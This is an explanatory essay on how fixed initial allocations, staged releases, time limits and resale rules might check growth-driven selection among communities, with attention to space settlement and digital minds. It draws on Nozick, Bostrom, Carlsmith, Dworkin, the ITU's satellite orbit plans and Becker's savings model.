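# Fixed Shares and Growth Limits as Remedies for Competition That Favours Expansion

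## Why open expansion favours communities that grow

Writers on the long-term future have proposed fixed shares and growth limits for a world of many communities, each living in its own way and free to spread into unowned territory. Both rules are meant to check expansionist selection, the process by which communities that grow or acquire faster come to hold a rising share of people, resources or power, whatever the merit of their values. A fixed share gives each claimant a set portion of the resources before anyone occupies them. A growth limit restricts how fast or how far a community may expand afterwards. Much of the discussion concerns the settlement of space and digital minds, which run on computers and can multiply as fast as hardware allows, but the same problem arises wherever people may live as they like and some communities grow faster than others.

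### Free association and the size of communities

The best-known defence of letting people sort themselves into separate communities is the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), by the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick. Nozick thought people differ too much for any one society to suit them all, so he proposed a framework in which many utopias could exist side by side. People may found a community on any pattern, join any that will admit them, and leave when they wish. A community may bind its own members by rules that a state could not justly impose on everybody, such as compulsory equal sharing or a ban on certain books. The central authority's few duties are to stop communities from invading one another, settle disputes they cannot settle peacefully, and protect each person's right to leave. Nozick left several hard cases open, including what a departing member owes to a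 community that paid for their education.

The framework is based on a thought experiment in which each person can create a world and its inhabitants by imagining them, and those inhabitants can imagine worlds of their own and move there. A world is stable if none of its inhabitants can imagine another lasting world they would rather live in. In *The framework for utopia*, the philosopher Ralf Bader applies this definition to real communities. He counts a community as utopian for its members if it is stable in this sense, and the framework succeeds if every community within it is utopian. Bader adds that the stability must come from real preference, not from people being forced to stay or finding it too hard to move.

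None of these conditions concerns size. A community that all its members prefer to any alternative passes the test whether it holds half the world or a billionth of it. The thought experiment can ignore size because anyone who dislikes a world can imagine another, and room never runs out. But real communities draw on a common stock of land, energy and materials. Nozick saw that they would interfere with each other, and he gave the central authority the job of preventing seizure. However, a community that seizes nothing and settles the empty land first breaks no rules. Nozick's separate theory of property includes a proviso against acquisitions that leave other people worse off, but it doesn't limit how large one owner may become relative to another.

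Nozick also expected the framework to work as a filter. People would try out communities, abandon those they disliked and copy those that flourished, so that over time the surviving communities would be ones people wanted to live in. Growth acts as a second filter at the same time, favouring communities that have more children, save more of their income or settle new land sooner. Sometimes both filters favour the same community, since an attractive way of life draws recruits. But the framework does not guarantee this, and a community can satisfy its members completely while its share of the world shrinks.

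### The arithmetic of unequal growth

Suppose that community A begins at size A₀ and grows at a constant rate g₁, while community B begins at B₀ and grows at g₂. "Size" may stand for population, wealth or territory. With continuous compounding, the ratio between them after t years is:

A(t) / B(t) = (A₀ / B₀) · e^((g₁ − g₂)t)

The two growth rates affect each side's share only through their difference, the growth gap. If a community starts with 1% of the total and grows one percentage point a year faster than everyone else, its ratio to the rest starts at 1 to 99 and is multiplied by e^(0.01t) after t years. The community holds half the total after about 460 years, when e^(0.01t) reaches 99. It holds 90% after about 680 years and 99% after about 920.

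The slower side need not shrink. If it grows at 1% a year and its rival at 2%, then by the time the rival catches up, the slower side will be 99 times its original size and the rival 9,801 times its original size.

| Growth gap (percentage points a year) | Years to reach half, starting from 1% | Years to reach half, starting from one millionth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4,600 | 13,800 |
| 1 | 460 | 1,380 |
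| 5 | 92 | 276 |

The opening ratio affects the time to the outcome only through its logarithm, so cutting the initial share ten-thousandfold, from 1% to one millionth, only triples the wait. Dividing shares equally at the outset therefore gives no lasting protection by itself if the growth gap persists.

Constant growth rates are a simplification. Growth eventually reaches the limits of the available resources, and if holdings are secure by then, each community's share stays fixed from that point. If nothing were left to claim after 230 years in the example above, the faster-growing community would end with about 9%. The final shares therefore depend heavily on how long unclaimed resources last, which is one reason this literature discusses space so much.

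A community with a high birth rate grows more slowly if many of its young people leave for neighbouring communities, so the right to leave limits expansion. If the yearly loss offsets the advantage in births, the communities' shares stay constant. But selection also favours retention, because among communities with many children, those that keep their members will outgrow those that do not.

### Bostrom's argument about what competition selects

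Unequal growth would not be a great worry if the fastest-growing communities were also the most valuable. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) argued that nobody should count on this. He said that evolution's record of producing minds, language and culture may owe a good deal to luck, so it is weak evidence that evolution will go on producing better things. Observers would find a history of success behind them however rare such histories were, because planets where life failed early have no observers. He added that even a dependable trend could reverse if conditions changed.

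He described two ways it might turn, both involving uploads, which are digital minds that reproduce the workings of particular human brains. In the first scenario, competing uploads hand over more and more of their mental work to specialised modules that do it more efficiently, beginning with arithmetic and ending with decisions about their own lives. Uploads that prefer to think for themselves survive for a while as hobbyists, then lose ground. The result could be an enormously intelligent economy in which nobody is conscious. In the second scenario, the workers remain conscious, but play, friendship and art disappear because constant drudgery produces more.

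Bostrom argues that nothing of the kind has happened yet because humans are in an evolutionary disequilibrium. Their desires took shape under older conditions and do not aim at the largest possible number of descendants; couples in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support. Human reproduction is also slow. These two limits have allowed the economy to outgrow the population, raising average incomes. Digital minds would remove the second limit entirely, because a copy needs no childhood. Bostrom thought that a population of uploads might double in days or less. If a community doubled every day while its rival stood still, it would grow from 1% of the total to half within a week. Unless something restrained the copying, average income would fall towards subsistence, where few traits that use resources without earning any could survive.

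The valued traits might survive because they are useful as signals. People throw parties and write poetry partly because such displays are hard to fake, much as a peacock's tail is. Bostrom considered this possibility but did not find it reassuring. Many displays in nature serve sexual selection, which agents that reproduce by copying would bypass. Advanced agents might hire auditors to inspect one another instead, and any display that did survive might have no value in itself, like the public destruction of wealth in contests between chiefs. These replies do not prove that play or beauty would vanish, but they show that usefulness as a signal is weak protection for them.

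Bostrom also distinguished two ways of being outcompeted. Agents who stay conscious and enjoy things for their own sake, whom he called eudaemonic, might lose their resources and die out. Or they might survive without shrinking in number while their share of the population and its wealth kept falling, which is the case the growth formula describes. Bostrom considered the second outcome a disaster too, because others would consume space and matter that eudaemonic agents could have put to better use.

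That judgement is open to dispute. Someone who wants only a secure home for their own way of life loses nothing when strangers fill distant galaxies. Bostrom himself allowed that agents without inner life could do good on balance if they increased total resources enough to make up for the smaller share. A falling share is a loss only when the community would otherwise have held more, or when the decline leaves it unable to defend what it has.

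Bostrom argued that restraint by some communities does not solve the problem. A community may tax drudgery and subsidise leisure, but if this lowers its output, selection among communities favours the unrestrained ones. He saw two possible responses, which were to prevent the troublesome agents from arising or to change the conditions so that the valued traits are an advantage. He rejected the first as a general solution because growth and learning keep producing new characters, and because some people alive today would gladly copy themselves without limit. Blocking every such variant might require forbidding all experimentation. Fixed shares and growth limits belong with the second response, since they reduce the advantage of rapid expansion. Bostrom concluded that only a singleton, a single highest-level decision-maker able to prevent threats to its own supremacy, could sustain such a policy.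 He saw no strong reason to assume either that the bad scenarios are the default or that they are not.

### Races that agreement can stop, and races that it cannot

If all the communities dislike where competition is taking them, they might agree to stop competing. In a July 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that this works for one kind of competition but not another.

In the first kind, every party would prefer less intense competition. Two states build large arsenals because each fears the other, though both would rather have small ones and spend the savings elsewhere. Space settlers might burn resources to travel faster, as in a race the economist Robin Hanson modelled, though all would have more left if everyone slowed down. A credible agreement leaves each party better off by its own standards. Reaching one may be very hard, but nobody wants the waste itself, and Carlsmith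 was fairly hopeful that better technology would make commitments easier to trust.

The second kind begins from what the AI researcher Paul Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption. Roughly, it holds that any strategy an agent with bad values could use to gain influence is also open to a similarly placed agent with good values. Carlsmith gives the example of a utilitarian competing with a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Both can gather resources in the same way, and they differ only in what they do with them at the end. Under this assumption, people whose labour had lost its market value could still keep their influence if capable AI systems competed on their behalf.

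Communities with locust-like values, Carlsmith's label for values that aim only at growing and consuming resources as fast as possible, can expand in a way that others cannot copy. Such a community might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. Anyone who wanted the galaxy for some further purpose, even for paperclips, would refuse to do that, because it would destroy what they were competing for. They also cannot negotiate a slower pace, because the locust-like community regards slower growth as a plain loss. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), a proposal for governing space settlement, lists the spread of such values among the dangers of an open scramble for space, but notes that nobody knows how much speed a settler could gain by burning a star's energy.

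Milder asymmetries could have the same effect. Carlsmith mentioned that agents could be at a disadvantage if they refuse to lie or steal, must protect fragile biological bodies, or pause to reflect while their rivals press on. Some values may also spread more easily by persuasion than others, and parents who do not mind what their descendants value need not spend effort passing on their own values.

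The locust case is extreme, and Carlsmith conceded that it is a little unfair, because he could pick, from all possible values, the rival best suited to defeat his own. Real competition may never produce that rival. He also doubted that competitiveness forms a single ranking, since A may beat B and B beat C while C beats A, and in that case no fixed growth gap describes the contest. Yet even a community that cares only somewhat more than its neighbours about expansion for its own sake, and grows half a point faster because of it, overtakes them in time if the difference lasts.

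Carlsmith was less sure that a world of pure competition would be bad than his label "locust" suggests, and he said he regretted using a word that likens other beings to pests. Successful expanders would have to build spacecraft and solve new problems, so they would probably be highly intelligent. If any mind that can model itself and the world is conscious, there would also be a great deal of consciousness. He was more doubtful about pleasure and beauty, and he noted that cooperation for advantage offers little to the weak. On the other hand, continual adaptation might produce a changing variety of forms instead of endless copies of one design. Carlsmith still thought it plausible enough that the result would be terrible, and he held that the best futures would need considerable limits on competition, at least against locust-like values. He also warned that an authority strong enough to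 impose such limits could bring stagnation or tyranny.

### The routes to a larger share

A community can gain influence without attacking anyone, and it has at least five ways of doing so:

- Numbers: its members have more children, or make more copies of digital minds.
- Wealth: it saves and invests more, so that its output and bargaining power rise even if its population does not.
- New territory: it reaches unclaimed land or star systems before others do.
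- Purchase: it buys holdings from owners who are willing to sell.
- Recruitment: it persuades outsiders to join and keeps the members it has.

Conquest would be a sixth route, but free association forbids it from the start, and it becomes available only if enforcement fails. The peaceful routes reinforce one another. Wealth pays for ships, new territory supports a larger population, and a larger population can send out more recruiters. A rule that blocks one route may therefore do little more than redirect effort into the others. For example, a community that has reached a population ceiling can still grow rich and buy out its neighbours. Each proposed remedy closes some routes and leaves others open, so each should be judged by whether a growth gap could persist through the routes that remain.

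## Dividing resources before anyone expands

An initial allocation divides resources into fixed shares so that communities can't gain a larger share by capturing unclaimed territory. A community gains nothing by reaching a star system first if the system already has an owner. Other routes to a larger share stay open. Communities can still multiply, save and recruit within their own holdings, and they can buy out their neighbours if owners are allowed to sell.

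Several proposals for dividing space appeared in 2025 and 2026, when some forecasters of rapid AI progress had come to think large-scale settlement might begin within decades. Governments have tried the idea on a smaller scale since 1977 by reserving orbital positions for countries that had no satellites to put there.

### What an allocation must specify

The designers have to say what they are dividing, because equal areas or equal numbers of stars may differ greatly in usefulness. On the Moon, only a few sites are ideal for telescopes. A galaxy near the limit of reach has little appeal for anyone who wants to keep in touch with Earth, because the expansion of the universe will have made a return trip impossible by the time a probe arrives. Designers can divide rights instead of places, for instance by granting use of a site for a fixed number of years.

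Dividing resources in advance also requires a list of claimants and a date for drawing it up. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill asks whether an equal division among all people would include future generations, past generations or digital people, and admits that he has no good answer. The date matters most for digital minds. Suppose each person receives one share and a community of a million digital minds can double its numbers every day. After 14 days it has more members than the present human population, so announcing the headcount even a few weeks ahead would encourage digital minds to race to copy themselves before it.

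The organisers could count only those who existed before the announcement. They could also treat all copies of one mind as a single claimant. This second option comes from a critique of one of the 2026 proposals, *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, whose author suggested it when a reader raised the loophole. It requires a test of how far two copies must diverge before they count as two people.

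New people will come into existence after the resources are divided, whatever the date. The designers can hold back part of the resources for them, or leave them to live on what their parents or makers own. Without a common reserve, a community that doubles its population halves its members' average holding and takes nothing from anyone else, which removes one reason to multiply. But a child's prospects then depend entirely on its parents or makers. No one can calculate an equal share for everyone who will ever live without knowing how many people that will be.

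MacAskill also raises questions about how the resources would be used. Owners might create beings that suffer terribly, and dividing the resources would not by itself stop them. Someone must also decide how many star systems to leave untouched as nature reserves, and how much to govern collectively rather than give to individuals.

### First occupation, equal shares and lotteries

If governments reach no agreement, the likely default is what MacAskill calls "seizers keepers", where the first country or company to grab a resource holds it indefinitely. The stakes are large even within the solar system, because the sun gives off roughly a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. A country that captured much of this energy before its rivals could outgrow them all without going to war. Beyond the solar system, if star systems are easier to hold than to conquer, the first wave of the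 fastest possible probes might permanently settle who owns nearly everything.

First occupation needs no list of claimants and no agreement on values, and it gives territory to people who are ready to use it. However, it rewards the willingness and ability to grab territory, the traits that expansionist selection already favours. In Forethought's *Better Futures*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse warn that a tiny number of owners could end up in control, at the expense of moral diversity.

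MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider giving equal shares to everyone alive at the time, with limited opportunities to trade them. They worry that many people would have no use for their shares, squander them or use them to cause harm. A third option, keeping most of the cosmos as a permanent nature preserve, appeals to some environmentalists and to people who prioritise preventing suffering, but anyone who thinks a planet of flourishing lives is better than a barren rock would see it as an enormous loss. MacAskill and Moorhouse endorse none of these rules, and they expect that any allocation would be a catastrophe according to some moral views.

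Equal shares per state would be easier to administer, because states already have governments, borders and seats in international bodies. But a citizen of a country of 100,000 people would have 14,000 times as large a stake as a citizen of a country of 1.4 billion. Making shares proportional to population would remove that disparity, but each share would still go to whoever controls the state, and a dictator could gain power over settlements far larger than any country on Earth.

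A lottery gives people equal chances instead of equal holdings. The state of Georgia used lotteries in the early nineteenth century to distribute land it had taken from the Creek and Cherokee nations, so the land in a "first" division may already have occupants. Lotteries suit resources that cannot be split, and they leave less room for bargaining than a negotiated settlement. If each claimant draws a single large lot, the results will be very uneven. Drawing many small lots tends to even out the luck but scatters each claimant's holdings.

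### Dworkin's auction

An auction can take into account that people want different things. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin described one in "Equality of Resources" (1981). Shipwreck survivors land on an uninhabited island where nobody has a prior claim to anything. Each receives the same number of clamshells, which are useless except as money. An auctioneer proposes a price for each lot and adjusts the prices until every lot sells. Any survivor may ask for a lot to be split into smaller ones.

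Dworkin judged the result by an envy test. A division passes if no survivor would rather have someone else's bundle of resources than their own. Envy here means only this preference, not resentment. The auction passes because each survivor could have bought any other survivor's bundle for the same number of shells.

Identical bundles would also pass the test, but Dworkin thought them inadequate. Someone in charge of the division could trade everything on the island for plovers' eggs and old claret, then give each survivor the same amount of both. Nobody would envy another's share, but a survivor who hated eggs and claret could fairly complain. In the auction, all the survivors' tastes help determine what the lots are and what they cost.

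Suppose three claimants each have 100 tokens to bid on 10 star systems near Earth and 1,000 distant ones. Ada and Cleo want to live near other people and have no use for distant systems. Ben wants as many systems as possible and doesn't mind where they are. The bidding settles at 20 tokens for a near system and a tenth of a token for a distant one.

| Claimant | Near systems | Distant systems | Tokens spent |
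|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 5 | 0 | 100 |
| Cleo | 5 | 0 | 100 |
| Ben | 0 | 1,000 | 100 |

Nobody wants to swap, because Ada and Cleo each prefer five near systems to a thousand distant ones they can't use, while Ben prefers the thousand. An identical split would have given each claimant about three near systems and 333 distant ones, which all three like less.

Yet Ben now owns 99% of the systems. The envy test compares bundles by the claimants' own preferences and, like the test of a stable community in Nozick's framework, takes no account of size. An auction can therefore give most of the territory at the outset to the claimant who cares most about quantity, which is the result advocates of fixed shares want to avoid. Ada and Cleo might bid for distant systems as a safeguard against Ben one day using his thousand systems to dominate them, and Ben would then get fewer. But they would do this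 only if they looked far enough ahead, and they would have to give up some of the near systems they wanted.

Dworkin rejected the "starting-gate" theory, which holds that equal shares at the start justify whatever follows. Once the survivors start to farm and trade after the auction, their wealth diverges, so he applied the envy test to whole lives and counted a person's work as part of the bundle. If one survivor grows rich by working long hours, the others can object only if they would take on those hours to get that wealth. To reduce differences that come from talent, he proposed taxes modelled on the insurance that people would have bought against lacking marketable skills. Applied to communities, his approach would seem to let a frugal community outgrow neighbours who could have saved as much. It would be less permissive when a community pulls ahead only because its members happen to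 be able to copy themselves.

### What a galaxy might cost

Dworkin's survivors all have the same purchasing power. An auction in which people bid with the money they already own would turn out very differently. In early 2026, the researcher Thomas Kwa made a rough estimate of what a galaxy might cost. The reachable universe contains as much ordinary matter as about 20 billion Milky Ways, or 2.5 for each living person. If all those galaxies together were worth as much as the world's assets, about $500 trillion, each would cost $25,000. Kwa's lower figure of $250 values them at 1% of world assets. He thought that if galaxies sold for less than that, whoever held power centuries later would call the sale unfair and reverse it.

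Both figures refer to money invested in the stock market today, and Kwa described the range as a weakly held guess. It assumes that ordinary investors can earn the average return through an economic upheaval, and that ownership survives it. A person with $1 billion could buy 40,000 galaxies at the upper price or 4 million at the lower one, while an equal division would give the same person two or three.

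The essay *On Owning Galaxies* argues that people who believe shares in AI companies will one day buy galaxies are failing to imagine how much advanced AI would change. One reader replied that property rights might well survive if companies build AI that follows their specifications, because those specifications are unlikely to call for redistributing all wealth. An allocation made in advance has value only in futures roughly like that one, where some authority still honours old claims.

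### The AI 2040 scheme

The most detailed recent proposal is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which a group of forecasters published in July 2026. Its scenario, also known as Plan A, is a recommendation, not a prediction. The United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, after which superintelligent systems help human governments plan the settlement of space. *AI 2040* covers the division of galaxies in an epilogue and a separate supplement on space governance. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the group feared a discussion of which type of auction to use for galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

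The epilogue distributes claims to space broadly and lets people trade them for assets on Earth. According to *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, some people then buy up other people's galaxies, so ownership of the cosmos permanently reflects the distribution of wealth from before advanced AI. The epilogue also mentions a plan to give 10% of resources to people who behaved altruistically, and the supplement discusses a waiting period before anyone may sell their claims.

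One reason to fix a rule early, according to the supplement, is that people who expect bargaining power to decide the shares will spend the period of fastest AI progress competing for advantage instead of cooperating to reduce its dangers. The critic agrees, but thinks that tradable claims recreate the problem, because anyone who expects existing wealth to buy galaxies has a reason to get rich quickly and to resist safety measures that cause delay. The critic also doubts that rewarding altruism would help much, since people would learn to perform whatever behaviour earned the reward.

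Readers who discussed *AI 2040* online disagreed about how many people would sell. One estimated each person's ticket at about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe and doubted there was enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority. In Kwa's range of prices, buying every claim would take all the world's assets at $25,000 a galaxy, but at $250 it would take about $5 trillion, which the richest buyers could plausibly raise.

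The same reader objected to giving large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics. Another replied that the scheme forbids slavery and torture, and that agreeing to live and let live had ended many religious wars. They then disagreed about whether settlers could use AI to keep their descendants faithful to one creed. If they could, an equal division of territory would permanently divide it among the beliefs people held when they were counted.

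### Staged release and temporary rules

Resources need not all be divided at once. One proposal in the supplement is to release 10% now, 10% after a century, 10% after a millennium, and so on. This leaves something for people who come into existence later and lets the organisers correct mistakes from the previous round. The expansion of the universe would carry only a tiny fraction of galaxies out of reach in a century or a millennium. But if each release date were ten times as far off as the one before, the final 10% would be released after ten billion years, when a large part of it would be unreachable.

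The effect on growth depends on how the organisers divide the later rounds. In the earlier example, one community starts with 1% of the population and grows one percentage point a year faster than everyone else. If the organisers divide each round equally among everyone alive at the time, this community gets 1% of the first round, 2.7% of the one held after a century and more than 99% of the one held after a millennium. Staging would then reward population growth more than a single division at the start would. Selling the later rounds to the highest bidder would reward growth in wealth in the same way. The organisers could avoid both effects by dividing every round among the original claimants or their heirs, but then newcomers whose parents are neither original claimants nor heirs would again receive nothing.

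*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* proposes allocating space in stages, by distance. Everything within 1,000 light-years would be allocated now, and some future competition or civic process would assign each further shell of 1,000 light-years. If resources were spread evenly through space, the shell between 1,000 and 2,000 light-years would hold seven times as much as the original sphere, and the next shell 19 times as much, so most resources would remain unallocated for a long time. The paper concedes that later rounds would need some adjustment if people can use their early holdings to enhance themselves, since the winners of one round would otherwise start the next with an advantage.

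MacAskill argues for time limits on the rules themselves, so that any major new law or institution would end after, say, 20 years unless people renewed it. He cites Thomas Jefferson, who told James Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. He also cites Intelsat, the multinational organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began under interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. Starting with temporary agreements helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

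MacAskill thinks such clauses are especially suitable for space resources, because nobody yet knows the right way to use them. The limit could also be set in "subjective" time, so that the law ends after a certain amount of computation. For digital minds running a thousand times as fast as human brains, 20 calendar years would feel like 20,000. The effect of expiry matters as much as the date. If a ban on claiming star systems lapses, a scramble for them begins, so the party that expects to win has a strong reason to block renewal. If private titles lapse and the systems return to common ownership, the owners have the strongest reason to push for renewal.

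MacAskill also recommends delaying the division. Countries could require multilateral approval for claims, or agree on restrictions that take effect only when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. A new treaty could require international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system, and he thinks governments might accept this without much resistance while such travel still seems remote.

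The philosopher Rebecca Lowe, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How to allocate space rights?* (2024), would build the time limit into ownership. People would compete for temporary rights to plots in space by paying a rent that varied with supply and demand, and they would keep all the profit from permitted uses. They would get part of the rent back for meeting conditions inspired by John Locke's limits on property, such as using the plot in a way that helped to reduce poverty. A first occupier could not keep a plot for ever, but a community that had grown rich could keep outbidding others each time the leases came up, unless the conditions or a cap prevented it.

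### Very small holdings and common ownership

In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib argue that these worries give too much weight to the first division, because trade rearranges whatever distribution a society starts with. John D. Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie gained enormous early leads in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Owners of a resource have no monopoly on new ways of using it, and if they hoard it, high prices encourage others to invent substitutes. Governments can also break up firms that grow too powerful, as the United States did with Standard Oil.

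Goldstein and Salib conclude that clear, individual, medium-sized bundles of rights tend to work best, even if the owners got them by seizing them first. They object to both of the usual alternatives, common ownership and very small holdings. When everyone owns a resource in common, nobody has much incentive to improve it and each user has an incentive to take too much. When it is split into very small holdings, anyone whose project needs many of them must find and bargain with every owner, and a single owner can hold out for an extortionate price.

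Fragmentation is a serious objection to equal shares, because eight billion claims to scattered stars would be very hard to combine. The objection is weaker if galaxies are divided equally, since each person's two and a half galaxies would hold hundreds of billions of stars. Designers could also let people pool their shares in a trust or a community.

The argument from trade is weaker as a reply to expansionist selection. Markets move resources to whoever will pay most, and a community that saves everything for further expansion may be able to pay more than its neighbours. It is also not obvious what could replace matter and energy, as other fuels replaced oil for some uses. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that an outcome can be efficient in money terms and still bad for welfare. They would correct this with taxes and transfers, which require a government with authority everywhere the resources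 are held.

### The division of satellite orbits

A satellite in geostationary orbit circles the Earth once a day above the equator, so it appears to stand still in the sky and can serve the same region continuously. Satellites that use the same frequencies interfere with each other if they are too close together. At a spacing of two degrees, the orbit has room for 180 slots. The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for radio and telecommunications, coordinates their use. Its constitution describes the orbit and the frequencies as limited natural resources to which countries should have equitable access.

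The ITU runs two systems. The one used in many frequency bands is first come, first served. A country files for a position, negotiates with countries that filed earlier, and gains protection from interference once it completes the process. As the orbit filled, countries without satellites feared that nothing would be left for them, so the members set aside other bands and gave each country a predetermined position there, to use whenever it was ready.

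Foggia and Mendas trace the development of the reserved plans in *Effective space plans for satellite connectivity and broadcasting*. A 1977 conference gave ten television channels to each member state outside the Americas, and a regional conference added the Americas in 1983. A further plan in 1988 covered general communications. The ITU treaty text defines each national allotment under that plan as an orbital position, 800 megahertz of bandwidth and a service area covering the country's own territory. Large and small states get the same bandwidth. Other operators could use the reserved bands in the meantime, but an earlier rule quoted in a 2023 ITU conference document limited this use to 15 years.

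The reservations have lasted for almost half a century, and many countries have put satellites into service under theirs, but the system has needed repeated revision. The 1977 plan assumed analogue television, and the members had to rewrite it in 2000 for digital broadcasting. Some national entitlements deteriorated, and 41 administrations obtained replacements in 2023, according to the ITU. In 2019 the members created a special procedure for states that want to serve their own territory but need more than their original allotment allows, as ITU's *The Fixed-Satellite Service Plan (Appendix 30B)* explains.

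One option for handling states that joined after the plan was complete would have given their requests priority over satellites already in or near operation. GSOA, a trade association of satellite operators, opposed it because a neighbour's new claim could force a working satellite to shut down. Letting others use a reserve until its owners claim it makes good use of the resource, but those users will resist handing it over.

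The first-come system had a different weakness. Filing cost nothing, so countries asked for far more positions than they needed. The ITU's *Plenipotentiary Conference 1998* (1998) describes the resulting "paper satellites", which tied up positions that no satellite used. Some countries wanted a reserve for the future, while others hoped to lease or resell their positions to the highest bidder. The members considered a deposit refundable only after launch, but could not agree on it. In 1997 they adopted a weaker rule that required filers to disclose their manufacturer, launch provider and delivery dates.

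The trade magazine Via Satellite (2004) reported that the disclosure rule had little effect on the backlog of filings. Fees to cover processing costs seem to have done more to reduce it. Some countries probably rushed to file before the fees began, but requests then fell markedly. The wait for processing was 129 weeks in 2002, down from 154 (Via Satellite, 2003), though more efficient processing may explain part of the improvement. The members had refused to let the agency design the fees as a deterrent, because they regarded filing as a sovereign right. Backlogs have since returned, and the ITU's *Contribution by Argentina* (2026) proposes new measures to reduce them.

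Tonga, a Pacific kingdom of about 100,000 people, became the best-known case. *Globalization, Stateless Capitalism, and the International Political Economy of Tonga's Satellite Venture* (Van Fossen, 1999) describes how an American who had been a planner at Intelsat noticed that Intelsat had neglected to claim satellite positions over Asia and the Pacific. In March 1990 Tonga filed for 16 positions, almost 9% of the total, although it had no satellites. A private company, Tongasat, planned to rent them out for about $2 million a year each. Intelsat and several of its member countries protested. In 1991 Tonga agreed to keep six and give up the rest, but it soon added three more, becoming the world's sixth-largest holder of approved claims.

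Tongasat leased slots to a company that used cheap Russian satellites and charged less than the established operators. The claims therefore brought unused positions into service, but van Fossen found that the venture enriched members of Tonga's ruling elite and contributed little to the country's development. The king's daughter held 40% of Tongasat at the outset and chaired its board. In 2003 Tonga moved an elderly satellite into one of its slots, and Via Satellite's *Tonga Maneuvers To Save Slot* (2003) noted that sceptics could see the satellite as a placeholder to stop the agency from taking the slot away.

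Tonga obtained its slots through first-come filing, not through the plans that reserve a position for every country, so its case is better evidence about free claims than about equal shares. It still suggests that claimants who hold a valuable right but lack the means to use it might end up making it available to a large operator. Peter de Selding reported in *SpaceX files 29,988-satellite W-band network, using Kingdom of Tonga as regulatory home* that in October 2023 SpaceX, by then the world's largest satellite operator, filed through Tonga for a network of 29,988 satellites in low orbit. Very few organisations can launch a network of that size, although every state has the same right to file for one.

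## Whether shares may be sold

An equal division stays equal only if owners cannot or do not want to pass their shares to anyone else. Suppose two communities start with equal wealth, which grows at 3% a year in the first and 2% in the second. The first holds 73% of their combined wealth after a century, 88% after two centuries and 99% after about 460 years.

Territory is different, because star systems don't compound. If two communities each own 50 systems and may not sell them, the thriftier one can build better equipment on its own 50 but can't end up with 60. If sales are allowed, the thrifty community can offer its savings for its neighbour's systems, and a neighbour that would rather live well now may accept. Both sides may think each sale sensible, but if the neighbour sells 1% of its remaining systems every year, it has 18 left after a century and about half of one after 460 years.

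### Becker's most patient household

The Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey suggested in 1928 that differences in patience would eventually divide society into a thrifty class with everything it wanted and an improvident class living at subsistence. The economist Robert Becker worked out a version of this idea in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (1980). In his model, each household lives for ever, or cares about its heirs as much as about itself. Each discounts the future at its own constant rate, so a household with a 3% rate cares 3% less about each further year. All households earn the same return on capital and foresee future prices correctly, and none may borrow against future wages. In the long run, the household with the lowest discount rate owns all the capital, and the others live on their wages.

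A household saves while the return on capital is above its discount rate and spends its capital while the return is below it. Suppose one household discounts at 2%, another at 3%, and capital returns 2.5%. The patient household saves, which adds to the stock of capital and pushes the return down towards 2%. At that point the patient household is content to hold what it has, but the impatient one goes on spending until its capital is gone. In the simplest version of the mathematics, where satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption, each household's consumption grows at this rate:

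growth of consumption = return on capital − discount rate

Both households earn the same return, so the difference in patience makes the patient household's consumption grow one percentage point a year faster than the other's until the impatient household runs out of capital.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that a household's patience never changes, but a thrifty founder may have extravagant grandchildren. *Pareto-Optima for a Generalized Ramsey Model* (2019) points to variants in which the most patient household does not end up with everything. In one of these, by the economists Robert Lucas and Nancy Stokey, people become less patient as they grow richer, so the richest household accumulates wealth more slowly. A community that can fix its members' values, or a digital mind that doesn't age, might fit Becker's assumption better than any human family has.

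Traits other than patience could also produce this outcome. *The Preference for Wealth and Inequality* models an economy in which some people want wealth for its own sake, and want it more strongly as they get richer. Inequality then tends to rise whenever the interest rate exceeds the economy's growth rate, and the economy moves towards extreme concentration of wealth. Ordinary households still do well in the model because the abundant capital raises their wages.

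Advanced AI might take those wages away. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay written with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the economist Philip Trammell argues that once capital can fully replace labour, nearly everything will eventually belong to those who were richest at the time of the change, or their heirs, and specifically to those among them who save the most and invest for the highest long-run return. *Dos Capital*, a reply, points out that this forecast assumes humans will remain the main owners of capital and manage it sensibly in a world where AI outthinks them, and that governments will respect private property indefinitely, however much one person owns.

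In Becker's model the outcome depends on differences in patience, so the worry remains even if everyone becomes more patient. Longer lives could have that effect, since, as Goldstein and Salib point out, people who expect to live for thousands of years have strong reasons to care about the distant future. But a community that discounts the future at 0.1% still loses its capital to one that discounts it at 0.05%, only more slowly.

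### The Wilt Chamberlain argument

Free exchange tends to upset any division of shares, and Nozick thought this was an objection to the division. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* he asks readers to start from whatever distribution they consider just, such as equal shares. The basketball star Wilt Chamberlain then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from every ticket sold. A million people come to watch him during the season, and he finishes with $250,000, far more than anyone else. The spectators were entitled to their money and chose to spend it on seeing him play, while people who stayed at home still have what they had before. Nozick asks how the new distribution could be unjust if the old one was just and people moved from one to the other voluntarily.

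He concluded that a government can maintain any pattern of holdings only by continually interfering in people's lives, either by stopping transfers they want to make or by taking back what they have transferred.

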